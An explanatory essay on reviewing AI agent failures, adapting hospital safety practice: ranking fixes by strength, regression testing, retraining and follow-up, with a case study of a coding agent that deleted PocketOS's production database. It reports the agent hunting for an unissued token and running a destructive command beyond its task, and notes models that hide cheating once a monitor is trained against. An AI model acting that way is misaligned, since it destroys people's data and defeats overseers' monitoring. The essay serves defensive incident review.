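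Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap between the team and an agent working alone, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points over the ordinary team. This matched the result of an agent working alone, although the effect varied across models. Also having the manager write a safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and worked most reliably.

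On a second programming task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same combination worked best, but one model still fell 8 points short and the explanation fitted less well. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents were doing a task rather than reviewing one. The result is still a good reason to name one agent and give it a written standard when several agents share the work of reading transcripts or making repairs. A person should own the outcome, because an agent can't answer for it next month.

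### Strong and weak changes

In 2001 the US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted an idea from factory safety and began ranking the changes that follow hospital investigations. A change ranks higher the less it relies on people to remember something or behave differently. The National Patient Safety Foundation uses the ranking and asks that every review produce at least one change ranked intermediate or stronger. No equivalent has become standard for agents, so the right-hand column is a proposal.

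| Strength | In a hospital | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Training, warnings, a new policy | A new line in the instructions, a stored tip |
| Intermediate | Checklists, software alerts, fewer distractions | A person's confirmation, a regression test, retraining |
| Stronger | Connectors that fit only the correct tube | A removed permission, a deletion that anyone can undo |

A new instruction is a weak fix because the agent has to notice it, apply it to the current case and give it priority over finishing the task. It may still help. In Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 touched a real company's system much less often after reading that access was not permitted. An instruction is also quick to add, so it is a sensible stopgap while someone builds a stronger fix.

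A confirmation step is stronger because the agent can't complete it alone. But people who approve fifty requests a day stop reading them, and the agent may find a route that doesn't require confirmation. Removing the permission works whether or not anyone is paying attention. It also blocks legitimate work of that kind, so a team might instead let the agent delete test data but not live data.

Hospitals seldom choose strong changes. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, gathered 4,579 recommendations from ten studies of hospital investigations. Only 223 were strong, about 5% of the total, or 7% of those that could be ranked. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, read 300 investigations of the most serious incidents at Australian health services. They rated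 43% of the recommendations weak and 51% medium, which leaves about 6% strong. Nearly half of the contributing causes the investigators listed concerned the people involved, so it isn't surprising that they recommended more training.

The line between weak and medium recommendations is unclear. Lea and colleagues counted improvements to a policy as medium, whereas the Foundation lists a new policy as weak. This doesn't affect the share of strong recommendations, which is low in both studies.

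A more serious objection is that nobody has shown the ranking to be right. Lea and colleagues found that studies mostly judged recommendations by their place in such a ranking or by whether the incident recurred, and that few studies reported recurrence fully. Like Bowditch and colleagues, they found little evidence that hospital investigations make patients safer. According to *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis*, the frequency of events that kill or seriously harm patients has barely changed in recent years. Weak recommendations may be part of the reason, but poor investigation or follow-up could also explain it. The ranking rests on long experience in engineering and a plausible mechanism. Agents offer a better chance to test it, because a team can run the same task hundreds of times with each type of fix, such as an instruction, a confirmation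 step or a removed permission, and count the failures.

### Regression tests and retraining

A regression test checks, after every change to a system, that an old fault has not come back. For an agent, the team rebuilds the situation that led to the failure and runs the agent in it again whenever someone changes the model, the instructions or the tools. If a failed test blocks the release, the test protects fairly well against that fault. It does not restrain an agent that is already running, so it belongs in the middle of the ranking.

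Ordinary software gives the same result each time, so one passing test is enough to confirm a fix. An agent that makes a mistake in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of getting through ten reruns without making it. A team would need 59 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. It should therefore set a tolerable failure rate and a number of runs before it starts testing.

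The test should also examine the steps, because an agent can reach the right answer after doing something dangerous. Huo and colleagues report that developers rarely automate such checks. Developers look at an agent's steps in one set of tools while debugging and keep their tests in another, so a bad step they notice seldom becomes a test. In open-source agent projects, only 7% to 8% of tests concern qualities such as security, privacy and resilience.

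Only the model's developer can retrain it. Retraining can improve behaviour in situations nobody foresaw, which removing a single permission cannot do. But its effects are partial. Extra training reduced the bias in Mythos 5's reasoning but did not eliminate it.

Retraining can also make a problem harder to see, as OpenAI found in its research on cheating. If a developer penalises the runs that a monitor flags, the model may continue the behaviour but stop writing about it, so the monitor flags fewer runs.

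One precaution would be to keep at least one way of detecting the behaviour out of the training, and to judge the result by that alone. Checking outside systems for unauthorised changes would be a good choice. If retraining cuts the monitor's flags from 50 to 5 per thousand runs while unauthorised changes stay at 40, the developer has mostly taught the model not to reveal the behaviour. If both fall, the improvement is more likely to be real. This precaution is a proposal, and it stops working once the developer trains against the held-out measure too.

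### When to close a review

Teams often make a change weeks after agreeing on it, and many agreed changes can be dropped in the meantime. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* surveyed health staff in Australia and other countries, and the vast majority disagreed that hospitals reliably carry out recommendations. Closing a review when the report is finished hides any failure to carry out its recommendations.

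The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, asks for at least one measure for each change. A process measure confirms that people made the change, and an outcome measure shows whether it worked. For example, a hospital that wants staff to clean their hands might watch 100 encounters with patients over a week and expect 95% compliance, then look for a 20% fall in infections. If an agent used a password that nobody gave it, the process measure could be whether that password still works, and the outcome measure could be how often agents still try to use such passwords.

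ASHRM (2025), an American association of healthcare risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the review's last meeting. Attendees check the measures, design new changes if the first ones failed, and escalate anything unfinished. Later audits should confirm that staff have kept to the plan for 12 to 18 months.

Agents need a different timetable, because a company may replace the model several times in 18 months and each new model may respond differently to the same instruction. It would make more sense to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, and to reserve fixed dates for checking things like permissions, which tend to loosen gradually.

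### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live database that customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote an account of the incident the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

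The agent ran in a programming tool called Cursor, using Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token (a kind of password for software) that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the company's whole account at Railway, its hosting provider. A single command then deleted the live volume within nine seconds.

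The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered all the data, according to the provider's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The newer backups had seemed lost because the deletion hid them from the customer. Crane had accurately reported what he could see after 30 hours, but a review written that weekend would have overstated the permanent loss.

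The severity of this run would be enough to select it for review, but Railway had an earlier warning. On 13 April a customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* after deleting the wrong volume with the same command and losing live data. An employee replied that Railway's 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made through its dashboard, and that this command deleted data immediately and permanently. A risk-based system would have given the customer's report a high score, whether a person or an agent had typed the command. The agent used the same command eleven days later. Railway's software eventually marked the customer's request as "solved" because nobody had added to it.

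PocketOS and Railway would each need a review, ideally led by someone other than Crane or the engineers who designed the command. The reviewers should start with the session log rather than the agent's "confession", which attracted far more attention. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on a later interview with Crane, warns that such an explanation may be unrelated to what caused the action. Reviewers should treat it as a hypothesis, which gains support if the log shows the agent making that guess before it ran the command.

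The confession is also useful because it quotes the rule, which barred the agent from running destructive "git commands" unless the user asked. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. Rewording the rule would be a weak change when stronger ones were available, though a reviewer could easily conclude that it was needed.

| Contributing cause | Change | Strength | Position at the start of May |
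|---|---|---|---|
| The command deleted data at once | Hold deleted volumes for 48 hours | Stronger | Done |
| Backups disappeared with the volume | Delay the deletion of backups too | Stronger | Done |
| The token reached the whole account | Limit each token to its task | Stronger | Railway promised to look at how users choose |
| The agent could read the token | Store tokens where agents can't reach them | Stronger | Not public |
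| The rule mentioned only git commands | Reword the rule | Weaker | Not public |

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the 48-hour delay on 1 May, a week after the deletion. The delay is an excellent fix because it protects customers from careless people and faulty scripts as well as from agents. But Abdelwahab's claim that the problem "can't happen moving forward" goes too far, because the delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but a volume that nobody uses at weekends could be deleted on a Friday evening and be unrecoverable by Monday.

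The two companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. Both are partly right, because the narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit which projects or environments a token can reach but not what it can do there. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion, but one for managing the live site's addresses might still have been able to delete the live data.

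The missing safeguards explain how one command could do so much damage, and ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, blames the architecture and not the model. But the agent also went looking for a credential it hadn't been given, and deleted something nobody had asked it to touch. PocketOS should therefore send the log to Anthropic and Cursor as well as repairing its own set-up.

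To test the repairs, PocketOS could build a copy of the staging environment with the same mismatch, leave a token in an unrelated file, and connect the token to a dummy system that records deletions without carrying them out. It could then run the agent 60 times and count how often it tries to delete the volume and how often the attempt would have succeeded. If the agent tries ten times and no attempt would have succeeded, the new permissions work but the agent still tends to use whatever credentials it finds. The company should then search for other tokens the agent can reach.

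Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, had told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had tests for it. The tests Abdelwahab describes cover Railway's own agent, but Cursor's agent called Railway's systems directly. Tests have to cover every route an agent can take, including direct calls like this one.

ServiceNow suggests judging a company 30 days after an incident by whether it can show that the same behaviour would now fail. Railway could close its action item on delayed deletion by deleting a test volume through the old command and restoring it the next day. It could not yet close the action item on tokens, for which it had announced no design or date.
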